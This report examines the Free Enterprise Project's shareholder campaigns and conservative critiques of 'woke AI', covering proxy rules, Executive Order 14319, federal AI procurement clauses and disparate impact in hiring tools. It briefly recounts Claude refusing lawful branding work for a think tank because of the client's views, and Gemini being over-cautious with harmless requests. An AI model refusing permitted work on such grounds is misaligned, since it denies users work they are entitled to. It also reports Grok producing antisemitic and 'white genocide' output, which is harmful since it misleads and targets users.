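# "Woke AI" in the Free Enterprise Project's Campaigns and the Wider Conservative Critique

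## The Free Enterprise Project, shareholder proposals and the term "woke AI"

The Free Enterprise Project (FEP) is the shareholder-activist arm of the National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank in Washington. It uses its rights as a shareholder in large American companies to oppose corporate policies that it regards as progressive politics. In 2025 and 2026 it extended this campaign to artificial intelligence, objecting mainly to ideological bias, censorship and viewpoint discrimination, meaning worse treatment of people or speech because of the opinions they hold or express. Much of the American right makes the same complaint about "woke AI", a critics' term for AI systems whose answers they think put progressive ideology ahead of accuracy. The term appears in the title of Executive Order 14319, a July 2025 presidential order on which language models federal agencies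 may buy. FEP has published little on AI, so any account of its position rests on a small number of documents, and its older campaigns explain much of their content.

The National Center for Public Policy Research (2025) dates its founding to 1982 and calls itself non-partisan, free-market and independent. By its own figures, 94 per cent of its support comes from individuals, who make more than 350,000 contributions a year, and less than 2 per cent comes from corporations. It started FEP in 2007. The center's *About The Free Enterprise Project* calls the project the "original and premier opponent of the woke takeover of American corporate life". FEP puts resolutions to votes at annual meetings, presses executives and directors in person, sues companies, comments on regulations, drafts legislation and advises other shareholders how to vote. Its stated aim is for corporations to respect their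 fiduciary obligations (roughly, the legal duty to act in the interest of the company and its shareholders) and stay out of "political and social engineering". The center's *Wall Street Journal Front Page Features National Center Activism* (2024) describes the aim more briefly as getting companies out of progressive politics and "back to neutral".

FEP's published list of its victories includes a change to Facebook's news feeds. By FEP's account, Facebook took humans out of the process in favour of "a more neutral algorithm" after Justin Danhof, then FEP's director, questioned Mark Zuckerberg about anti-conservative bias in the feeds. The list gives only the order of events, so it is hard to know how far FEP caused the change. In that dispute FEP treated software as the remedy for human bias, whereas the complaint about woke AI is that the software has taken on the bias of the people who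 built it.

According to the online database InfluenceWatch, Danhof ran the project from 2012 to 2022, and the attorney Scott Shepard succeeded him. Stefan Padfield, who had taught law at the University of Akron for over fifteen years, joined in June 2023 and became executive director in January 2025. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Stefan Padfield Named as Free Enterprise Project's New Executive Director* (2025) credits his arrival with a record number of proposals and new energy in the project's litigation, including its successful suit over Nasdaq's board-diversity rules. He then left for the Heritage Foundation, a larger conservative think tank, which announced the move on 2 February 2026 in *Heritage Enhances Free Enterprise Efforts with New Initiative and Expanded Team* (2026).

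By June 2026 Steve Milloy held the post. His official biography, the National Center for Public Policy Research's *Steve Milloy*, says that he launched the Free Enterprise Action Fund, a conservative activist mutual fund, in 2005, and calls him "the driving inspiration" for FEP. He is a biostatistician and lawyer by training and a former coal company executive, and he served on the first Trump administration's transition team for the Environmental Protection Agency. His public work has mostly concerned environmental science, not technology. FEP therefore produced its 2025 AI documents under Padfield and those of the second half of 2026 under Milloy.

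### How a shareholder proposal works

FEP mainly uses shareholder proposals, which are usually non-binding requests that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most shareholders vote by proxy instead of attending. The company sends them a proxy statement describing the matters to be decided and a proxy card for marking their votes. A proposal that is missing from the card has little chance of passing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires companies to print shareholders' proposals under Rule 14a-8. This federal rule lets small shareholders put their proposals before other voters. Its first version dates from 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026).

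The requirements for filing a proposal are modest. The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, requires a filer to have held voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Shareholders may not pool their holdings to reach these amounts, and each may submit only one proposal per company per meeting. The filer must offer times to discuss the proposal with the company, keep the shares until the meeting, and present the proposal there in person or through a representative.

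A shareholder proposal, including its supporting statement, can be up to 500 words long. The request usually begins with the word "Resolved" and might ask the board to publish a report on some risk. The supporting statement argues for the request. Shareholders vote on the resolved clause, which may be mild even when the supporting statement is strongly worded.

A company may refuse to print a proposal on any of thirteen grounds, such as that it concerns the company's ordinary business operations or matters too small to be relevant to its business. Another ground is low support in past votes. If a subject won less than 5 per cent on its only previous vote, the company may keep it off the ballot for the next three years. The threshold rises to 15 per cent after two votes and to 25 per cent after three or more. If no exclusion applies, the company prints the proposal, normally with a reply from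 the board recommending a vote against. The company must show the filer this reply at least 30 days before it files its final proxy statement.

Almost all shareholder proposals are advisory because the states that charter corporations give boards of directors the power to manage them. A proposal can generally ask the board to act but not order it to, although proposed bylaw amendments can be binding. A board may therefore ignore an advisory proposal even if it wins a majority, but boards have become less likely to do so over time. The Congressional Research Service cites one study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004, in which the rate of implementation nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40 per cent.

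Companies sometimes act on an issue even after shareholders heavily reject a proposal about it. In 1970 activists put two proposals on social responsibility to General Motors, and both received less than 3 per cent of the vote. Within months the company appointed its first African-American director and set up board committees on its environmental and social record. The timing does not prove that the campaign caused these changes, but activists who file proposals that are certain to lose usually do so in the hope of similar results.

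Left-wing activists largely opened this route. In the early 1950s SEC staff let the Greyhound bus company omit a proposal that it consider ending segregated seating, and in 1952 the SEC wrote an exclusion for proposals made mainly to promote political, racial, religious or social causes. The commission reversed course in the 1970s, after a federal court cast doubt on that exclusion in a case about Dow Chemical's manufacture of napalm. From 1976, companies also generally could not use the ordinary-business exclusion to omit proposals with significant policy implications. Anti-ESG proposals, which oppose a company's environmental, social or diversity policies, reach the ballot in the same way.

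*The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that anti-ESG proposals made up about a fifth of those that went to a vote in 2026, and that none passed. Proposals about AI, from filers across the political spectrum, rose from 12 in 2024 to 20 in 2026. All the AI proposals that had a result when the paper was written also failed, with median support of roughly 10 per cent and a high of 26 per cent.

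The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta, which owns Facebook, control the outcome of shareholder votes. Both companies have a class of shares that carries ten votes apiece, and the founders own most of it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent at Meta. If a founder with 60 per cent votes no and everybody else votes, a proposal backed by a quarter of the outside votes gets 10 per cent (0.25 × 0.40), and one backed by every outsider gets 40 per cent and still fails. The published figures at such companies therefore understate outside support, in this example by a factor of two and a half. A published result of 1 per cent would still mean only 2.5 per cent support among outsiders.

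A company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal could ask SEC staff for a "no-action letter" saying that they would not recommend enforcement if it did so. In November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop ruling on nearly all such requests for the 2026 season. Zepralka and colleagues found no material rise in the rate at which companies excluded proposals, although the threat of lawsuits became a greater concern for both companies and shareholders.

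The rule may not last much longer. In August 2026 the SEC's staff stopped answering exclusion requests altogether, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026). On 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that it exceeds the commission's legal authority and intrudes into state law. If the rule is rescinded, a shareholder's right to put a proposal on the company's ballot would depend on state law and company bylaws. Boards can often change those bylaws without a shareholder vote, as the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026) points out in *Lobby Day*.

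FEP opposed the plan, although it was a deregulatory step by Republican appointees. Milloy (2026), in *SEC's short-sighted shareholder proposal move could lock in left's corporate gains*, accused the commissioners of preserving what left-wing activists had already won while leaving his own side to state laws that favour management. Some of his usual opponents also object, including Andrew Behar, who heads the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow. Behar (2026), in *As You Sow CEO*, calls the plan an attempt to silence shareholders and thinks a final rule is likely now that the comment period has closed (on 20 November). A final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings, which would put FEP's usual way of raising AI with companies in doubt.

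### From ChatGPT's poems to Google's Gemini

*'Woke' vs. 'based'* (Daniel, 2023) traces early complaints about "woke" AI, which began within weeks of the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. In December, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that training AI to be woke amounted to training it to lie, and that the consequences would be deadly. The following February, users found that ChatGPT declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump, saying it gave only neutral and informative answers, but then wrote one praising Joe Biden. OpenAI had restricted the chatbot's answers to keep out hate and harassment, and critics concluded that the restrictions favored the left. At the end of that month, Musk posted a meme in which "based AI" (slang on the right for the opposite of woke) frightens off "woke AI". Anyone could repeat the poem test, and the term stayed in use, but two poems are weak evidence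 of bias because a chatbot may answer the same request differently on another day.

It reached a far larger public a year later, in February 2024, when users of Gemini, Google's new AI model, noticed that its image generator had trouble producing white people even where history called for them. Douthat (2024) collected the examples in *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, written for the *New York Times*. A request for a German soldier from around 1943 produced African and Asian faces in Wehrmacht uniforms. Requests for Vikings, ancient Romans and the American founders had similar results. Users also reported that Gemini refused to depict groups specified as white while depicting others, and that it responded to a request for an image in the style of Norman Rockwell with a lecture on harmful stereotypes.

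Google first conceded that the historical images had "missed the mark", and on 22 February it stopped the system from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range is plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. In August 2024 Google began restoring images of people with a newer image model, starting with paying subscribers.

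This explanation is convincing for the images of soldiers and Vikings. A general instruction to vary ethnicity, with no exception for history, would produce such pictures even if nobody at Google wanted them. Douthat's case relied more on Gemini's written answers. One journalist found that Gemini would argue for remaining childless but not for having a large family, and that it refused on ethical grounds to provide a recipe for foie gras but described cannibalism as a nuanced issue. Excess caution might explain a refusal, but it less easily explains why the refusals favored one political side, if they did. The examples came from users who were trying to elicit objectionable answers, and nobody had drawn a systematic sample. Douthat had no doubts, and called "woke A.I." a technical description, not an insult.

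### Political bias, discrimination and catastrophe

The Gemini affair also shows how easily people misunderstand each other when they discuss "the risks of AI", since they use that term for at least three different things.

Political bias is a slant for or against opinions, parties or politicians. The way to test for it is to give a system requests that differ only in political direction and compare the responses. The Trump and Biden poems are the simplest example.

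Discrimination against protected groups concerns what happens to people because of their sex, race or another legally protected characteristic. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool had been trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men, and this result could have happened without anyone intending it. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more than others, even without intent.

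Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, for instance because people lose control of it or because it helps someone build a weapon. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This kind of danger does not depend on the political views of the model or its user.

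The word "bias" covers both political slant and discrimination, so two shareholders can each demand that a company report on bias in its AI and want opposite things. A remedy for one can also look like an example of the other. Google varied the ethnicity of the people in its AI-generated pictures to avoid showing only one group, and critics saw the results as ideological. Until recently, shareholders worried mostly about matters other than political slant. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists the subjects of these proposals, including workplace discrimination, misinformation and weapons development, but has no heading for political slant.

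Some critics see political bias in AI as part of the risk of catastrophe. Musk implied this when he said that woke AI would be deadly, and Douthat argued for it. He reasoned that if AI remains a better search engine, a slanted chatbot is an embarrassment that users can mock or abandon, but if its builders are right that they are making something close to a god, their ideology becomes a danger to everybody.

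## The conservative case against "woke AI" and the July 2025 executive order

Douthat's argument depends on AI becoming something close to a god, but most conservative critics assume much less. They argue that a few companies build the systems from which people will get a growing share of their information. Staff at these companies shape the answers in ways users cannot see, so a hidden slant could affect what a whole country reads and writes. In the critics' view, this would harm free speech and truth even if the technology never improved again.

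Burtell and Mahmood (2026) make this case in *AI Transparency*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. They argue that whoever controls how AI answers has some influence over a great many decisions, since lawyers already use it to prepare cases and doctors to support diagnoses. They see a precedent in the social media companies, which they accuse of banning Trump, suppressing a story about Hunter Biden's laptop and censoring dissent about COVID. A chatbot company has more direct power because its product writes the text itself, while a social network can only promote or bury what its users post.

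The small number of chatbot companies matters a good deal here. Social networks tend towards monopoly because each new user makes the network more useful to the others. Chatbots have no comparable network effect, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a rival in a minute. But switching helps little if the rivals all lean the same way, as the critics believe they do.

Burtell and Mahmood describe how a model acquires a slant. It first learns from a vast amount of text and picks up the biases in it (they single out Wikipedia). The company then refines the model using people's judgments of its answers, and much of this work goes to contractors who employ college students and workers abroad. Finally, the company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies each user's request and that the user normally does not see. Filters may also block or alter the model's answers. The training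 text and the raters can introduce a slant that nobody intended, whereas the company writes the system prompt deliberately. As evidence that executives do want a slant, Burtell and Mahmood cite an April 2025 exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias its model towards "better policies", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked him for the "feature request" and said they would do it. The exchange can be read at least as easily as a joke, and it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed anything.

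The claim that users cannot see the slant is stronger. People noticed it in Google's image generator in 2024 because everybody knows roughly what the American founders looked like. Burtell and Mahmood argue that the same impulses shape answers about politics and culture, where no such benchmark exists. A lean in the average answer is much harder to catch than an outright refusal, which is easy to notice and which anyone can check by repeating the request. Suppose a chatbot sides with one party 60 per cent of the time on questions where an even-handed one would split equally. A single answer would not reveal the lean, and a tester would need about 200 answers to be reasonably sure of it.

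The clearest cases of hidden instructions changing a chatbot's answers come from Grok, made by Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on. In July Grok produced antisemitic tirades, which xAI attributed to outdated code containing an instruction to be "maximally based". Few right-wing commentators responded to the July episode, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

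One definition critics use covers any deliberate manipulation of a system's answers for or against a political viewpoint, left or right, so it would also make the "white genocide" replies woke AI. Most people don't use the word "woke" this way, but the definition makes for a better argument. If a critic objects to concealment, disclosure addresses the objection without anyone having to settle which views are true. It does little for a critic who objects to progressive content, since a company could publish its progressive rules and keep them.

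Some conservatives see government as a source of the slant. *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a December 2024 report by the staff of the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, accused the Biden administration of pressing AI companies to censor their models in the name of equity and fighting misinformation. The staff urged Congress to keep the federal government out of private decisions about bias and misinformation in algorithms and training data. That advice is in tension with the July 2025 order, in which a Republican president set conditions on the ideology of AI models, although only for those the government buys.

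### The Heartland Institute's complaint

A 2026 complaint concerns access to AI more than the content of its answers. Donald Kendal, who works at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank known for disputing mainstream climate science, wrote in a Blaze Media column about a colleague who was using Anthropic's model Claude to help design a Heartland website, climate-conferences.com. The colleague asked for ideas to make Heartland's branding more prominent, and Claude declined. By Kendal's account, Claude replied that Heartland was known for promoting climate change denial and that helping would make "climate misinformation more polished and persuasive". It also offered to help if it had misread the situation.

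Kendal accepts that AI systems should refuse to assist with fraud, violence or child exploitation, but his colleague had only wanted branding for a lawful website. He compares the refusal to a power company in the early days of electricity denying current to a newspaper because it disliked the editorials. He argues that if AI becomes as necessary to business as its makers predict, an organisation without it will fall behind, and AI companies will be choosing which causes prosper. Kendal expects pro-life groups, religious schools and gun-rights groups to be among the next targets.

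Kendal's column includes no reply from Anthropic. The story comes from an employee of the organisation that was refused and concerns a single conversation. Kendal does not give the version of Claude or the earlier part of the exchange. If everything happened as he describes, it would be a plain case of viewpoint discrimination, since the refusal was based on the client's opinions and not on the task, but a poor example of hidden bias, because Claude's reply included the reason.

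The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks because a newspaper had only one power company, whereas Heartland could take the same request to another chatbot within minutes. Human web designers also turn away clients whose causes they dislike, and few conservatives would want a law against that. Kendal's best answer is that a rule in a leading model affects everyone who uses it, while one designer's scruples affect only a handful of clients. The comparison would be stronger if the main companies adopted similar rules, or if customers had built their work around one model and could not easily switch.

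### What the order requires

Executive Order 14319 would not have helped Heartland, a private customer, because it governs what federal agencies buy, not what companies sell to the public. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) states in its preamble that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. The order may still have some indirect effect. Neil Sahota, a technologist who advises the United Nations, told NPR that companies might produce "anti-woke" versions of their chatbots to win federal contracts.

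Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, telling an AI summit in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat. Its definition of DEI in AI covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how the races and sexes appear in a model's output, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The definition therefore groups factual errors, such as changing the race of the American founders, with content that need not be inaccurate, such as an explanation of unconscious bias for a user who asked about it.

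The order supports its case with three examples, without naming the companies. One is recognisably the Gemini episode, by then seventeen months old. In another, a model would not produce images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. In the third, a model generated the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Christopher Rufo, a Manhattan Institute fellow and prominent campaigner against DEI, cited the same three cases in praising the order. He welcomed a refusal to buy systems that "default to black George Washington", in a post that Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025) quotes in full. The conservative site's own defence is more measured, conceding that Google has no doubt fixed some of Gemini's early problems but arguing that even a slight slant in a publicly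 funded system has consequences well beyond one search result.

The order allows agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) developed in accordance with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

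The ban on encoding ideological judgments applies only when vendors do so "intentionally," so it does not cover a slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone intending it. In this respect the order is the reverse of disparate impact, which does not require intent. The exception for accessible judgments gives vendors another way to comply. They may meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and the government should avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) where practicable. Read alone, these provisions would let a company sell the government an openly progressive model, but the order also requires neutrality, and the text does not settle which prevails.

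Each new contract must require compliance with the principles. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor breached it and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the system. Agencies must revise existing contracts where practicable. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, such as those used in intelligence and military operations, and gives the public no right to enforce it in court.

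### From the order to the contracts

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its director, Vought (2025), issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December, three weeks after the deadline. He repeated the two principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI", so the neutrality principle now forbids favouring any ideological dogma.

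For an ordinary purchase, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

None of these has to include a test of political bias. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, may also request system prompts, details of what the filters block, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. It may also request the results of bias tests, including tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, which gives them grounds to end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

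The guidance does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI for its own administration. It also exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Vought also recognised that neutrality matters more for some uses than others. For example, a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents has few opportunities to be partisan. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

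Agencies have since written the same two principles into their contracts in different ways. The strictest language is in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May. Unless a user requests a particular perspective, the AI system's default answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for this, with paired prompts where feasible, check compliance every year and fix any systematic bias at their own expense. If they fail, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system. The required tests cover both demographic and ideological bias, the two meanings of "bias" in these disputes. For now, the clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run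 most of the department's national laboratories, because the department found the policy hard to apply to research.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, took the opposite approach in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft of its standard clause. The draft contained both principles, restored the reference to DEI and banned encoding partisan or ideological judgments. It would also have prohibited AI systems from refusing government requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", which is close to what Kendal wants for private customers.

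Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies then objected to a revised draft, including to the "unbiased AI principles". GSA dropped most of that language from the final version. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must now make only "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually, and GSA removed the ban on encoding ideological judgments. GSA kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. It also capped what a contractor pays for removing a system at 25 per cent of the affected order's value.

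This clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). OMB's guidance still requires agencies to put the principles into their contracts, so an agency buying through GSA may need to add its own terms.

The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October, more than seven months after OMB's deadline for updating policies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory but that the military departments may adapt the templates to the purchase and its risks. So far, then, government practice consists mostly of paperwork. Neither Harper nor Will, in their October reports, describes an agency rejecting a model because of its politics.

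### Disagreements on the right

Some who want to stop woke AI doubt that an executive order is the right way to do it. RealClearMarkets' November 2025 opinion piece *Let's Prevent "Woke AI" Through Evidence, Not Edict* calls for evidence instead, and opens with an estimate that AI added 1.1 percentage points to American economic growth in the first half of that year. Padfield, who was then running FEP, also criticised the order.

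Burtell and Mahmood want Congress to require the largest developers to publish a "system specification" describing a model's intended values and how it handles different kinds of content. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar documents, but Burtell and Mahmood think them too vague to show whether a model behaves as its maker intends. They want the public to see where companies "set the ideological dial", but do not want government to decide the setting. Customers could then choose another model, and people suing a company for defamation or negligence could compare its conduct with its specification.

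Their plan is milder than the order because it would permit a progressive chatbot, but it reaches further because its disclosure rules would bind developers whether or not they sold anything to the government. It also fits better with an argument about concealment, because it treats a slant to the right the same way as a slant to the left. Its weakness is that it assumes people will read the specifications and act on them. Many users may never look, though journalists and competitors probably would.

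Burtell and Mahmood give child safety about as much attention as ideology. They cite the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing further. They also discuss AI assistance with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an Anthropic product to attack about thirty organisations. To address these dangers, they propose published safety plans, test results and incident reports, and whistleblower protections. A conservative who accepts the whole programme is therefore asking AI companies for much of what people worried about catastrophic risk ask for.

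Woke AI gets even less attention at the Heritage Foundation. In *Technology and the Human Person*, Swanson and Richards (2026) call the threats to children "most worrisome", including addictive content, pornography and "toxic ideologies". They mention the "specter of a woke AI monopoly" once, and their remedy is competition among several AI systems. On severe harm, they reject both the effective altruists, whom they describe as secular doomers who favour aggressive intervention, and the accelerationists, who think the benefits far outweigh the risks. They prefer "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards" but do not specify them. They are clearer about opposing a pause in AI development while China competes and a patchwork of hurried state laws.

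Other groups are trying to move conservatives further towards safeguards. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that Public First Action, an AI safety group, had announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to raise support for safeguards among Republicans. The amount of money is weak evidence of how many conservatives already support safeguards.

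## The Free Enterprise Project's own arguments and campaigns on AI

FEP's main complaint about the July 2025 order is that it does too little. In *Trump Can Un-Woke AI By Addressing Disparate Impact* (December 2025), Padfield praised the order as a milestone but wrote that it had missed disparate impact, the doctrine that can make a neutral rule unlawful for its unequal effects. His concern here is software that sorts people in hiring, lending and criminal justice, whereas most critics of woke AI worry about what chatbots write. He thinks that personnel departments, school districts and technology firms have come to treat equal results between groups as the ordinary test of fairness, and that developers build this test into their algorithms. Such a system could favour one race over another even if it never writes about politics.

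Padfield doesn't name any AI system that developers have altered in this way. For evidence of harm, he cites the Manhattan Institute's Max Eden on school discipline policies based on disparate impact. His hiring case is hypothetical, but it shows where his argument holds and where it fails.

### A hiring tool and the four-fifths rule

Padfield imagines developers penalising a hiring tool for selecting more white or Asian applicants than black or Latino ones, even though the difference reflects objective qualifications. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and the tool selects 30 from A and 18 from B. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Here group B's rate is 60 per cent of group A's (0.18 / 0.30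 = 0.6), well below that threshold.

To pass with the same 48 openings, the employer would have to hire at most 26 people from A and at least 22 from B, so four jobs would move from A to B. (22/26 is about 0.85, while 21/27 is about 0.78.)

The crudest way to move them would be a lower passing score for group B, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race on employment tests. A subtler method works during training. A developer normally adjusts a model to make its prediction errors as small as possible. The developer can instead minimise

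errors + λ × |A's selection rate − B's selection rate|

where λ sets how much the gap between the groups counts. If λ is zero, only accuracy matters. As λ rises, the model may give up some accuracy to narrow the gap, which starts at 0.12 in this example. The developer could also reweight the training data or remove information that tends to differ between the groups. This is roughly what Padfield means by manipulating inputs and tweaking outputs. If the tool's original ranking measured ability correctly, four better-qualified people from group A would lose jobs because of their group.

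Amazon's abandoned hiring tool penalized the word "women's". Removing that penalty would narrow the gap between men and women and would probably improve the choice of candidates too. But other corrections could add a bias, and no one can determine from a ratio of 0.6 alone whether a correction removes a bias or adds one.

The ratio alone therefore does not decide a case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, sets out how a case proceeds under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the person suing can win by showing that the employer refused an equally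 effective alternative with less disparity. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established the doctrine, the employer lost because neither its high-school diploma requirement nor its intelligence test was significantly related to doing the job well. The law firm Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which excludes more women than men but is lawful if the work requires it.

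This defence exists for cases like Padfield's, in which applicants differ in their objective qualifications. He overstates the doctrine when he writes that it often requires institutions to alter outcomes until all groups are statistically equal. A better argument would be that employers may alter outcomes anyway to avoid being sued, since proving that a test is job-related can take a formal study and changing a few selections may be cheaper.

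Something similar happened in New Haven, Connecticut, where white candidates did better than others on a promotion exam for firefighters. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding them was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit. The case shows that the pressure exists and that an employer takes a legal risk by giving in to it. Padfield offers no figures on how often developers of hiring software give in.

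In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defends the disparate impact doctrine. She chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law. She argues that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can explain. Disparate impact lets a court examine whether the tool measures what the job requires. Without it, a rejected applicant would have to prove intent, which is hard when the tool's selection criteria come from old hiring records. Burrows and Padfield both want employers to hire on merit, but they disagree about whether an unequal result is a good enough reason to make an employer show that it did.

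### What federal policy already covered

Padfield describes the order inaccurately. He writes that it bars agencies from "procuring or developing" ideological AI and that it "mandates rigorous audits". The text in the Federal Register binds agencies only when they procure large language models. For models that agencies develop themselves, and for other kinds of AI, it only directs the White House budget office to list factors that agencies should consider when deciding whether to apply the principles. It does not require audits, but it gives vendors the option to disclose evaluations.

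These limits would also apply to his proposed amendment, "an express prohibition against weaponizing disparate impact". The order does not cover private companies that buy software to rank job applicants, and it also excludes much hiring software that is not a language model. His amendment would therefore affect his own hiring example only if the employer were a federal agency using a language model. An agency could already object to racial preferences in a model under the order's definition of DEI, though the order never mentions disparate impact by name.

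Padfield also leaves out an order that Trump signed three months before the one on AI. *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority, review pending cases that relied on it, and look for ways to challenge state laws that impose it. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that this pushes agencies to drop cases and ask courts to lift settlements already won. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule in the Federal Register (2025) that removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations for organisations receiving federal money, including two uses of the words "or effect".

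In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate-impact doctrine was unconstitutional and that only irrational or arbitrary hiring practices should create liability. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a plan to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

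None of this repeals Title VII. Parsons Behle points out that the June opinion is only advisory, and an employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Padfield is therefore right that the doctrine still influences how companies build hiring software. But Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, so a president cannot remove it by amending a purchasing order. That would take Congress or the Supreme Court.

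### The Microsoft proposal

FEP's one AI-related shareholder proposal at Microsoft's 2025 meeting was about censorship. That June, Microsoft had announced a European Security Program, which gives European governments free help against cyberattacks. In the National Center for Public Policy Research's *European Security Program Censorship Risk Audit*, FEP asked the board to report on the risk that governments would use the program to censor legitimate speech.

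According to the Free Enterprise Project, Microsoft said it would put AI "at the center" of the program, expand the reporting of cybercrime, and work with Europol's European Cybercrime Centre and the CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit. The group says both organizations also combat "online hate speech" or "harmful content", vague terms similar to those European governments have used against lawful opinion. It argues that Microsoft's AI could therefore help silence people, perhaps including Americans, and that the scandal could cost shareholders billions.

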